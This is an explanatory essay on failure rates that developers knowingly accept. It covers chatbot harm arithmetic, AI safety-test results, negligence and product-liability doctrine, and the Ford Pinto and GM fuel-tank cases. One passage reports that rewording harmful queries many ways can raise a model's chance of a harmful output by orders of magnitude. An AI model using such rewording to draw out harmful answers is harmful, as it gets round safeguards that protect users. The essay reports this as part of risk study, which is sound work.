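# Known failure rates that developers accept: how tort law, product safety and incident reporting treat them, and what should apply to AI

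## What an accepted failure rate is

An accepted failure rate is a rate of harmful failure that a developer knows about or has estimated, before or during a product's release, and goes ahead despite. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and 1 in 100 of those wrong answers hurts somebody, say by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The chatbot then gives 10,000 wrong answers a day, and 100 of them do harm.

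The company can predict that about a hundred people will be harmed tomorrow, but not which people. If the errors are independent of one another, about 95 days in every 100 will bring between 80 and 120 harmful answers, and a day with none will practically never happen. The same product looks safe to a single user, because someone who asks ten questions a day has a less than 4 percent chance of getting a harmful answer in a whole year. Makers of cars, vaccines and airliners were in this position long before chatbots existed. Liability law, safety regulation and incident reporting all have ways of dealing with it, and these often conflict.

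### The arithmetic

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability that a single query fails. The result depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater ran 90 safety-related prompts 100 times each through several language models and extrapolated to 100,000 queries of the same kind. If only harmful responses count, Google's Gemma 3N E4B would produce 5,361 failures and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would produce 1,262, a ratio of about four to one. If responses that merely fall short of a clear refusal also count, the figures rise to 19,504 and 1,715, a ratio of about eleven to one. Test prompts like these are harder to handle safely than ordinary queries, so the rates don't apply to everyday use, but failure rates there also depend on the definition.

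Another input is the share of failures that cause harm, the "1 in 100" in the example. It depends on the setting as much as on the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes weather prediction in aviation, where wrong forecasts are tolerable because crews update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the share of failures that cause harm even without reducing the failure rate.

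Engineers distinguish more strictly between errors, faults and failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions from an international standard: an error is a wrong state of the system or a human mistake, a fault is the form an error takes in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do its job within specified limits. Other standards define the words differently. By these definitions, a chatbot's "error rate" is mostly a failure rate. Khlaaf also objects to borrowing failure statistics from hardware, because electronic parts fail at random, while software failures are systematic, caused by the design and removed only by changing it. A failure rate therefore doesn't explain why software fails. It can still count harm over a given mix of uses, which is enough for the example, as long as nobody mistakes it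 for a fixed property of the model.

### Three marks

A failure rate is accepted when the developer knows it or could easily measure it, harm to someone is almost certain at the scale of use, and someone decides to proceed.

Measuring a failure rate is often cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of a shallow safety test at about $0.06 per model and the cost of sampling deeply enough to estimate a failure rate at about $0.95. Very rare failures are harder to measure. In the example, a trial of 1,000 answers would have only a 1 percent chance of turning up a harmful one. But developers can still forecast such failures before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. They used this trend to forecast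 behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

The decision to proceed is easy to overlook because it seldom looks like a decision to hurt anyone. Dobbe points out that to "mitigate" a risk already means accepting that some of it, which risk managers call residual risk, will remain. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes whether such a risk is accepted from whether it is justified, because people may put up with a technology when they lack information or alternatives. It therefore matters who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. In the example, the company accepts a risk that a hundred strangers a day bear. Calling a failure rate "accepted" therefore describes what the developer did and does not imply approval.

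Whether the result counts as an accident depends on the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines accidents as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which would include all hundred harmful answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that people cause "without realizing the consequences", which would exclude them, since the company realised the consequences and had a figure for them. Official definitions of an AI incident also differ. Dobbe sides with the narrower definition. He criticises the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, for classing malfunctions as "unintended harm" and looking mainly at what users intend. A lay user may be unable to spot a malfunction, but the developer can foresee it once its risks are known, and so should be responsible for preventing the harm.

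A developer that has counted its language model's past hallucinations, false statements the model presents as fact, can foresee more of them, even without knowing what causes them. This is statistical knowledge, which means knowing how many people will be affected but not which ones. The usual objection is that nobody can foresee a particular hallucination. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers this a real difficulty for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, because a negligent defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm. It also reports some scholars' answer that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when no single one is. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) goes further and treats fabrication as a calculable consequence of a model's architecture and input, and hence a foreseeable engineering risk.

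### What it is not

An unforeseen defect does not involve an accepted failure rate, because the developer does not know the rate in advance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen that nobody had noticed, let alone estimated a failure rate for.

An accepted failure rate does not include freak accidents. In the English case of Bolton v. Stone, a ball from a nearby cricket ground hit a woman on the head just outside her home. Lord Reid found for the defendant because the risk was "extremely small", as Weil recounts in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. That reasoning holds for one ground, but a firm that ran a million such grounds could budget for the injuries, and the same injury would then be part of an accepted rate.

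Misuse involves another person's choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies 1,901 AI incidents, counts as misuse any use outside the provider's intended purpose, including cases where the system worked as designed and someone used it to cause harm. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) gives the example of people who retrain an image generator on child abuse material to make deepfakes of minors. She adds that the maker may have a duty to provide safeguards once it learns of such misuse. I think the maker's knowledge matters here, because misuse that recurs at a steady, known rate starts to resemble a failure rate that the developer has accepted.

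Deliberate harm is the clearest contrast to an accepted failure rate, because the injury is the aim. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand mentions an earlier case in which boys "maliciously" cast a power boat loose from its moorings in Brooklyn, and it hit another vessel. The court in that case cleared the boat.

### Borderline cases

Some developers never measure their failure rate. Ford introduced the Excursion SUV in 1999 without a physical roof-crush test, according to a 2017 Nevada Supreme Court decision reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. Ford's internal guidelines required a roof strength-to-weight ratio of 1.725 for vehicles under 8,500 pounds. The Excursion's ratio was 1.25, but the guideline didn't cover it because its gross weight rating was 8,600 pounds. A company in this position has no known rate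 to accept. But if it could easily have measured one, treating it more leniently than a competitor that ran the tests would reward it for not testing. The first mark therefore includes rates that a developer could readily measure.

A failure rate may also be true only of the average user. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewording harmful queries 25 ways shifted the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that in the opening example 1 percent of the questions come from people whose phrasing carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, and everyone else faces no risk. The average is still 1 in 100,000 and there are still 100 failures a day, but they all affect that small group. A developer who knows only the average doesn't know that it has accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk for those people.

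Failure rates change after release as developers update models and users find new uses for them, so figures measured before release become outdated. Broadwater's estimates hold only for the prompts and settings tested and do not model these changes. A developer that keeps selling after the rate has changed is making a new decision to accept it, at least if the developer is still measuring the rate.

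### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The best-known attempt to define that level of care comes from *Carroll Towing*. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke away from a New York pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L.

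Precautions rarely eliminate a risk, so Weil reads P as the reduction in probability from taking the precaution. Suppose a guard on a machine cuts the chance of a $50,000 injury from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. P is then 2 in 1,000, L is $50,000, and P times L is $100. If the guard costs $60, a firm that refuses to install it is negligent. If it costs $120, the firm may leave it off, and the 3 people in 1,000 who are injured receive no compensation.

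Weil's main complaint is that even a court that applied the formula perfectly would leave victims with the cost of "reasonable" risks, and firms would do too much of whatever causes them. These risks include any accepted failure rate that passes the test.

When a precaution has a fixed cost, scale can determine whether it is negligent to go without it. Weil borrows an example of a factory that can end its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. The factory owes nothing when output is low and the neighbours suffer $110 of harm, but it must raise the smokestack when output is high and the harm reaches $130. Many software safeguards have a similar cost structure, because the same filter can serve a thousand users or a billion. A failure rate that was reasonable at launch can therefore become negligent simply because the number of users has grown.

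*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues against adding up small risks like this. Where many parties are involved, it argues, courts should compare burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the greatest expected loss. On that view, a million risks of one cent each would not justify imposing a $1,000 burden on one person. For accepted failure rates, this objection is strongest where the harms are trivial and weaker where the loss is a death and many customers would each pay a little for the precaution.

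### Strict liability, defects and warnings

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements are influential summaries of American law, endorsed it for sellers of defective products, even a seller who "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states have adopted the rule, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A plaintiff still has to show a defect, and the 1998 Restatement recognises three kinds.

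A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode. A bottler may know how many bottles in a million will burst, but it must pay for the injuries even if that rate was reasonable. Of the rules discussed here, this is the most favorable to victims of an accepted failure rate, but it applies poorly to language models, because every copy of a model is the same and works as built.

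The remaining type is design defect, a danger that the law judges excessive and that every unit shares because it is in the product's plan. Most American courts apply some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the danger against the product's benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Under the 1998 Restatement, the plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design. Under California's jury instruction, reproduced in Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, the maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff has proved the basic facts. Risk-utility weighing closely resembles Hand's. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* describes negligent design as a balance of the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of an effective precaution.

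Under the older consumer-expectation test, a product is instead defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. In the Excursion case, Rafael Trejo died in a rollover in 2009, and his widow presented evidence that Ford could have reinforced the roof for $70. The jury awarded $4.5 million. Ford wanted the risk-utility test, but the Nevada court refused to adopt it, partly because it found it unfair to demand an alternative design from plaintiffs when the manufacturer may control all the relevant information. The two tests can give different results for a product with a known failure rate, because a rate that no available design could improve may pass the risk-utility test and still be far worse than users expected.

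Software has mostly avoided such liability in the United States. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes this to software's intangibility, the lack of a settled standard of care and the disclaimers in user contracts, and expects the protection to weaken for AI. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product because of the scale at which it can do harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly covers software placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects "regardless of fault", in the words of the law firm Covington (2025). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but a developer that has recorded the failure rate can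 hardly use this defence. The developer also cannot blame drift in the system's behaviour after release, because it remains liable for updates under its control and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

Failure to warn is the third kind of defect, and it depends most directly on what the maker knew. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show, among other things, that the risk was known or knowable, that it posed a substantial danger when the product was used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it. Courts hold the maker to an expert's knowledge, so failing to look for a risk does not protect it from liability. The duty to warn lasts as long as the product is in use, but does not cover obvious dangers. Where a risk is unavoidable, as with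 a drug's side effects, the warning has to let people decide whether to use the product at all. For prescription drugs, the warning goes to the physician, who stands in for the patient. An AI tool that a doctor or lawyer uses on someone else's behalf raises the same problem, since the person at risk may never see the warning.

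## The tunnel builder who knows that someone will be hurt

A maker who knows of a danger has a legal duty to warn people about it. It is less clear whether knowing that a project will injure people makes it more blameworthy to go ahead. Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, examines this question in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (Boston University Law Review, 2012). He compares several imaginary people who all know they will cause serious harm, but whom the law treats very differently.

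### Agatha, Bertha, Clara and Eleanor

Agatha builds a tunnel carefully but still predicts that about a dozen workers will be seriously injured. Bertha takes fewer precautions, and her workers suffer about 30 percent more injuries, or 15 to 16 instead of 12. Clara sees a man in front of her car and drives over him. Eleanor crushes a trapped worker because she would otherwise lose her tunnel.

Agatha is not negligent and commits no crime. Bertha is negligent if the precautions she skipped would have cost less than the injuries they would have prevented, and she may be reckless if she knew they would have cost far less. The law treats Clara and Eleanor, but not Bertha, as having injured people intentionally. Both have committed battery, the tort of intentional harmful contact, and if their victims die they face a murder charge, because American criminal codes commonly class knowing killings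 with purposeful ones. Eleanor acted to save property, but that does not justify killing someone.

The cases differ in the kind of knowledge involved. Clara and Eleanor have individualised knowledge, because each knows that her act will harm a particular person, while Agatha and Bertha have only statistical knowledge. The degree of certainty can't explain the difference. If injuries on Agatha's site are independent of one another and average 12, the chance that everyone escapes injury is about 6 in a million, and Clara can hardly be that sure that the man under her wheels will die. The number of victims can't explain it either, as Agatha's project injures a dozen people and Eleanor harms one.

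The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts draws a similar line in its general volume on physical harm. Under section 1, people intend a result if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Comment e rules out a literal reading of this definition, which would make Agatha an intentional wrongdoer. A landowner who commissions a high-rise, a railroad company and a knife manufacturer can all confidently predict that people will get hurt, but they don't intend the injuries, and the knowledge alone doesn't make them negligent. The comment limits the substantial-certainty test to defendants who know that they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group of potential victims in one place. A chatbot company that expects to harm a hundred strangers a day among its millions of users is well outside that limit.

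Even Bertha's workers may have trouble collecting damages. Her carelessness caused only three or four of their 15 or 16 injuries, so if a worker knows nothing more about his own accident, the chance that it was one of those is about 23 percent. Courts ordinarily require a plaintiff to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. On a building site, the details of an accident usually show the cause, as when a worker falls where a guardrail is missing. Tracing a chatbot's false sentence to a training step that the developer skipped would be much harder.

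### Why scale does not add blame

Simons defends the law's leniency toward Agatha with two principles of invariance. Under the first, if taking a small risk once is acceptable, taking the same risk many times doesn't make the actor more culpable. Under the second, if exposing a few people to a risk is acceptable, exposing many people to it in the same way is no worse.

Suppose a delivery trip has a 1 in a million chance of killing somebody. A firm that makes one trip expects to kill nobody, but a firm that makes 5 million has a more than 99 percent chance of killing at least one person, and its managers know it. If knowing this were itself a serious wrong, the firm would have become a wrongdoer by growing, even though every trip was as safe and useful as the first. It could also escape blame by splitting into 5,000 firms that make 1,000 trips each. Each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing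 a death, and the public would face the same danger as before.

These principles work only if benefits and burdens grow in proportion to the risk, as they do for deliveries. The burden doesn't grow this way when a precaution has a fixed cost, like the factory smokestack or a chatbot's safety filter. A large developer may be at fault for omitting such a filter because it costs little per person at that scale, but the developer's certainty that someone will be hurt still doesn't increase its fault.

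### Risk concentrated on one person

The invariance principles explain why Agatha is no worse than someone who takes one small, reasonable risk, but not why Eleanor is so much worse than Agatha. Simons explains that difference with a further principle of special stringency, under which a risk is much harder to justify when it is concentrated on one person than when it is spread thinly over many.

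In his example, a driver rushing a patient to the hospital may go faster than usual, although this slightly raises the danger to everyone along the route. The driver may not run over a pedestrian who is blocking the road, even if stopping would cost the patient's life. This judgement seems to hold for larger numbers. Suppose that over ten years a city's ambulances save a hundred patients by driving fast and kill two bystanders. Most people would accept that, but few would let an ambulance crew deliberately run over two people to save a hundred patients.

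One reason for the difference is that when a risk is spread thinly over many people, they often share the benefit too. Anyone in the city may need an ambulance one day, and could sensibly agree in advance to a policy of fast driving. The pedestrian in the road has nothing to gain from that agreement. This argument is weaker when risk and benefit fall on different people, for instance when a doctor uses a chatbot to save time and the patient bears the risk of its errors. It also weakens as the group at risk gets smaller. A developer that knows only its system's average failure rate is in Agatha's position. If it learns that nearly all the failures affect one small group of users, its position becomes closer to Eleanor's, even if it can't name anyone in the group.

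Simons does not regard the distinction as absolute. Acting with statistical knowledge can be highly culpable when the risk is extremely unjustifiable. Someone who poisons three of the ten thousand bottles in a warehouse doesn't know who will drink them, but no court would treat that person like a careless builder. The poisoner gains nothing that could justify even a tiny risk, so it makes no difference that the victims are unknown. Purpose also matters, because under section 1 of the Restatement a person who wants to cause an injury intends it even if it is unlikely to happen.

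### Blame and payment

Even if Agatha is not to blame, a dozen workers are still injured. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, worries that AI will put many more people in the workers' position. He focuses mainly on tools that advise doctors, financial advisers and drivers. A patient can sue for malpractice if a doctor carelessly picks the wrong dose, but if the doctor reasonably follows a tool that is wrong in a small share of cases, the mistake is one of the "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" and not the doctor's fault. Suppose a hospital's doctors carelessly harm 100 patients a year, and a tool reduces that to 40. Sixty fewer patients are harmed, but the other 40 may have lost their negligence claims. They might still sue the tool's maker over a defect, but the doctors would then have escaped a duty of care by buying better software, which Selbst thinks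 the law should not readily accept.

Another approach is to decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that makers should generally pay for the harm their products predictably cause, including harm from chatbots' false statements, whether or not they were careless. His main historical example, workers' compensation, fits the tunnel well. About 150 years ago, injured workers mostly bore their own losses. Workers' compensation then required employers to pay a fixed sum for each injury regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers kept hiring, but they also installed safety devices and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell. Factories were changing in other ways over the same period, so the law doesn't explain the whole decline.

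Under such a scheme Agatha pays for 12 injuries and Bertha for 15 or 16, and no court has to decide what either of them knew. A developer could likewise treat its failure rate as a cost and pass it on to customers. Wentworth opposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, because they act like a ban on activities whose benefits outweigh their harms. Under his scheme, a company that accepts a failure rate callously therefore pays the same as one that regrets every injury.

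### Two bus companies

In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) object that negligence law is partly meant to detect this difference in attitude. They read Simons as showing that a company with statistical knowledge that someone will be hurt is ethically hard to distinguish from a person who knowingly harms a particular individual, even if the law can defend treating them differently. They themselves argue that a company operating at a large enough scale can pass the Hand formula, the usual test of due care, without taking any care to avoid hurting people.

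They imagine a bus company, Breakout, whose brakes fail completely in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity. This affects at most 1 in 10,000 rides, and the company can reasonably expect at least one crash in any two years. Safer brakes would cut profits nearly in half and either bankrupt the company or leave its main city short of buses, so the company passes the test. Breakout then buys a car service and discovers that customers choose the cars because the buses sometimes crash, which makes the crashes profitable. The board keeps the buses running and hopes for an occasional accident.

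A second company, Flakeout, has the same brakes but no car service. Its researchers report a way to replace the brakes at no cost. The board doesn't consider the proposal because it is comfortable with the current plan and has other things to do. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that both companies pass the test, even though Breakout wants the harm and Flakeout is indifferent to it.

Flakeout is the weaker example. If the free fix works, the burden of prevention is zero and the company fails the Hand formula. Helmreich and Pritchard leave open whether the fix works, but listening to the researchers would have taken only an afternoon, and a court could apply the formula to the company's refusal to listen. Breakout is the stronger example because it has no affordable alternative and, from the outside, acts exactly like a company that dreads every crash.

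A defender of the usual test can answer that Breakout's hopes are irrelevant. If a sadist becomes a dentist and does good work, his patients have no complaint. On this view, due care means only striking the right balance between harms and costs. Helmreich and Pritchard reply with a train conductor who takes a ten-minute nap on the emptiest stretch of the line. Anyone on the track during the nap will die, but the rest makes him more alert afterwards, and fewer people die overall. They think he would still be negligent towards someone he hit while asleep. If the railway should have hired a second conductor, the nap fails the cost-benefit test too. But the example keeps some force even if no second conductor is available, because for those ten minutes he isn't trying to protect anybody.

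They also cite a 1962 American case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*. A ship's captain learned that a seaman was missing, probably overboard, and kept to his course. The shipowner established that there was no reasonable means of saving the man, but the court still held that the captain should have turned back and searched. This is good evidence that the law sometimes requires an effort even when it is likely to fail. However, the captain knew whose life was at stake, which Simons calls individualised knowledge, so the case is little help in deciding what a company owes to strangers it can't identify.

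### Trying, and how easily harm could occur

Helmreich and Pritchard argue that both bus companies lack the "effortful stance". An agent takes this stance if it is disposed to ensure either that it can reasonably expect to harm nobody or that it is working to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. A careful truck driver meets this condition. His chance of injuring someone looks low, at 2 percent in their example, but over ten years of daily driving he will almost certainly injure someone. At any given moment he can still reasonably expect to hurt no one, and when a pedestrian steps out he brakes, swerves and honks. The precautions must also be sensible. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court found a landowner negligent even though he had gone to some trouble to stop his haystack from catching fire, because his precautions were poor.

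The owner of the trucking company seems unable to do the same. She knows when she sends out her fleet that it will injure someone this year, and she won't be in the cab to brake. Helmreich and Pritchard still reject a double standard that holds individuals to a duty to try but lets large organisations use a cost-benefit calculation. They think a company can take the effortful stance as long as risk is understood modally, as how easily harm could occur rather than how often it does.

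On the modal account, the risk of an event depends on how much the world would have to change for it to happen. Winning the lottery is improbable but modally close, because only a few numbers would have to come up differently. Much more would have to change for an ordinary spectator to hit the winning home run in the World Series.

For Breakout's buses, Helmreich and Pritchard compare two repairs at the same price. Option A is a brake that fails in only half of the dangerous weather conditions. Option B is a system that detects the weather and slows the bus to a safe stop. This system will sometimes break down, perhaps often enough that passengers have as many crashes as with option A. But only option B lowers the modal risk. The company expects crashes in bad weather with option A, whereas a crash with option B means that something has gone wrong, and someone will want to find out what.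 Nets under a bridge differ from a lower working height in the same way. The lower height makes falls less harmful but doesn't stop any of them.

In the bridge example, Helmreich and Pritchard hold that nets make harm modally distant even if faulty nets turn out to injure as many workers as falls did before. This is awkward, because the workers would be no better off. A safety regulator counting injuries would see no improvement, and would have good reason to prefer a dull change that halved the number of injuries to an ingenious one that left it unchanged. The modal account is more convincing as a way to tell whether a company is trying to prevent harm than as a way to choose between precautions.

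### A model with a fixed error rate

Helmreich and Pritchard give an example that is close to the case of language models, which they do not discuss. A firm sells a snack that kills anyone with a certain gene, which one person in a million has and no test can detect. The probability of harm is tiny, but the modal risk is high, since nothing unusual has to happen for a customer to die. Because the firm isn't trying to prevent the deaths, Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that it accepts them and fails to take due care.

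A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 looks much like the tunnel case. When it gets a dose wrong, the model has run in the same way as when it gets a dose right. Retraining it to fail half as often would be option A. Helmreich and Pritchard make a similar point about car racing in the mid-20th century. They would find a lack of due care whether the odds of a crash were 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, because the organisers' precautions did nothing to rule crashes out.

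The equivalent of option B would be to look up every dose in a pharmacy database and block any answer that doesn't match. A wrong dose could then reach a user only if the database was wrong or the lookup failed, and either would be worth investigating. But many safeguards for language models are statistical. Suppose a second model reviews the answers and misses 1 harmful answer in 20. The number of people harmed each day falls from 100 to 5, but those 5 are as predictable as the 100 were. Once failures settle into a steady proportion, "like a law of nature", Helmreich and Pritchard no longer count them as modally distant, even if nobody understands the cause. So once someone has measured how often a statistical safeguard misses, the harm it lets through no longer counts as distant.

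That seems to reward developers for not measuring failure rates. Helmreich and Pritchard answer a similar worry: due care depends partly on what an agent is able to consider at the time, but deliberately staying ignorant is not a reasonable way to try to avoid harm. A developer that could cheaply test its safeguard and chose not to would therefore fail to take due care.

Their account also allows a developer to measure its failures and still take due care, because it treats care as a continuing activity. As soon as a company discovers a regular proportion of failures, it has to revise the system so that the next failure would again be a surprise, even though it knows the new system will probably fail too. A developer can therefore release a system with a fixed error rate, as long as it doesn't leave the rate fixed. It could show its care by recording the kinds of failure it has found, what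 it changed in response and whether those failures stopped. A falling overall rate would support its case but, on a strict reading, wouldn't be enough, because option A lowers the rate too. A court might well be satisfied with a rate that kept falling, though.

Deciding how much effort is enough still requires weighing benefits against burdens. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that modal distance comes in degrees and that the distance required depends on both, so their account keeps much of the Hand formula. They also apply this weighing to medicines. A painkiller that kills a small, predictable share of patients has the same modal structure as the snack, but they think the manufacturer may be permitted to sell it, perhaps with society's blessing, because it harms a few people in order to help many more. The main differences from the snack are the size of the benefit and society's blessing.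 A chatbot that gives medical advice to people who can't reach a doctor is arguably like the painkiller, while one that offers the same advice as entertainment is closer to the snack. Even the first chatbot lacks the approval that a regulator gives a painkiller before sale, unless the law treats it as a medical device.

In one respect, a chatbot developer is better placed to try to prevent harm than the owner of a trucking fleet. It usually runs the model on computers it controls, so it can check each answer before the user sees it. When a filter flags a conversation as dangerous, the company holds information about a particular person, and its position begins to look less like Agatha's and more like Clara's. It is harder to say whether a company "knows" something that its software has detected but no employee has read, and neither Simons's cases nor the bus company examples resolve that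 question.

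## The Ford Pinto and how juries judge a calculated risk

A company's knowledge is easier to prove when its engineers have written it down. The best-known American example is the Ford Pinto case. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. Gray's family and Grimshaw sued Ford. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) gives the fullest official account of what the company knew. Because appeal judges have to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won, the opinion is a better guide to what a jury could believe than to Ford's side of the case.

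### The fuel tank and the cost of fixing it

Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. The stylists worked ahead of the engineers, and their design put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. European and Japanese makers preferred to put the tank above the axle in cars this small. Exposed bolts on the Pinto's axle housing could puncture the tank if a crash pushed it against them, as happened in one of Ford's own tests at 21 miles per hour.

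The fixes were cheap. A shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35 per car, a nylon bladder inside the tank $5.25 to $8, and a protected tank above the axle $9.95. For $15.30, Ford could have combined a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space. That would have kept the tank safe if a car like the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about the Galaxie's speed in the crash.

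Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that top management knew about both the danger and the fixes and went ahead to save money. A Ford report from April 1971 supported his testimony. It recommended delaying the addition of a bladder or a padded "flak suit" around the fuel tanks of all Ford cars, including the Pinto, from 1974 to 1976. The delay would save $20.9 million.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure. The reduced award was about a sixth of the saving in the 1971 report, although Ford also faced other lawsuits.

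The California Court of Appeal held that punitive damages require "conscious disregard" of other people's safety, meaning the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. Ford objected that almost any design decision could meet this test, because a safer design is nearly always possible. The judges agreed that the test should refer to probable injury, not merely possible injury, but they didn't think the jury had been misled. The distinction gives little protection to a company that sells millions of units, because almost any product sold in those numbers will probably injure somebody. The tank's poor performance at low speed and the low cost of fixing it counted against Ford.

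The judges also worried that a manufacturer might find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix a defect. They therefore doubted that compensation alone, which Wentworth's proposal relies on, would make companies fix dangerous products.

### What the Pinto memo calculated

The document that made the case famous is a different one. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told readers that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, had found the changes unprofitable. The analysis was a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reproduces its figures:

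| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit of the change** | | | **$49.6 million** |
| Cars | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
| Light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost of the change** | | | **$137.5 million** |

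The cost was nearly three times the benefit, so the change failed the test. In the popular version of the story, Ford used this calculation to decide that it was cheaper to let Pinto owners burn.

Gary Schwartz, an American law professor, corrected that version in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The memo dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers, and the $200,000 value of a life came from NHTSA. The dates don't fit that version either, because by 1973 Ford had been selling Pintos for years and Gray was dead.

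Schwartz writes that the Grimshaw jury never saw the memo. Viscusi agrees that the memo concerned rollovers and a proposed regulation, but writes that lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous. He also traces the memo's $200,000 figure to typical court awards. The appeal opinion fits Schwartz's account better, because the cost study it discusses at length is the April 1971 report, not the memo. That report covered the Pinto and described how much Ford could save by postponing protection for fuel tanks. Ford's managers considered it, so the popular story is partly right about their conduct even though it cites the wrong document.

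Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports his figures. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for all small cars, and its overall death rate was slightly below the average for subcompacts. But its death rate in rear-end crashes with fire was about 22 percent higher than that of comparable cars. Some of these were Volkswagen Beetles, which had no fuel tank in the back, so the comparison is a little unfair to Ford. The figures suggest the Pinto was an ordinary small car with one bad feature. An overall safety record can't show whether a company should have fixed a particular defect for a few dollars.

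The memo's result depended heavily on its value of $200,000 per death. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits of the fuel-leak change would have exceeded its costs at any value above about $690,000. Viscusi, an economist who supports this kind of analysis, thinks $200,000 was far too low. It roughly measures the income a family loses when someone dies, whereas the relevant figure is what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. For example, if 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $9.1 million in total for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at that amount when he wrote. In 1973 prices it is about $1.7 million, enough to reverse the memo's conclusion.

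### General Motors and the $4.8 billion verdict

General Motors made a similar calculation in 1973. Edward Ivey, an engineer, valued each death at $200,000 and worked out that preventing every fatal fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

His memo came up in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu that a speeding drunk driver had hit from behind. Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. Their lawyers argued that moving the tank farther from the bumper would have cost $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters that the company seemed to regard people as "just like numbers". A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1 billion.

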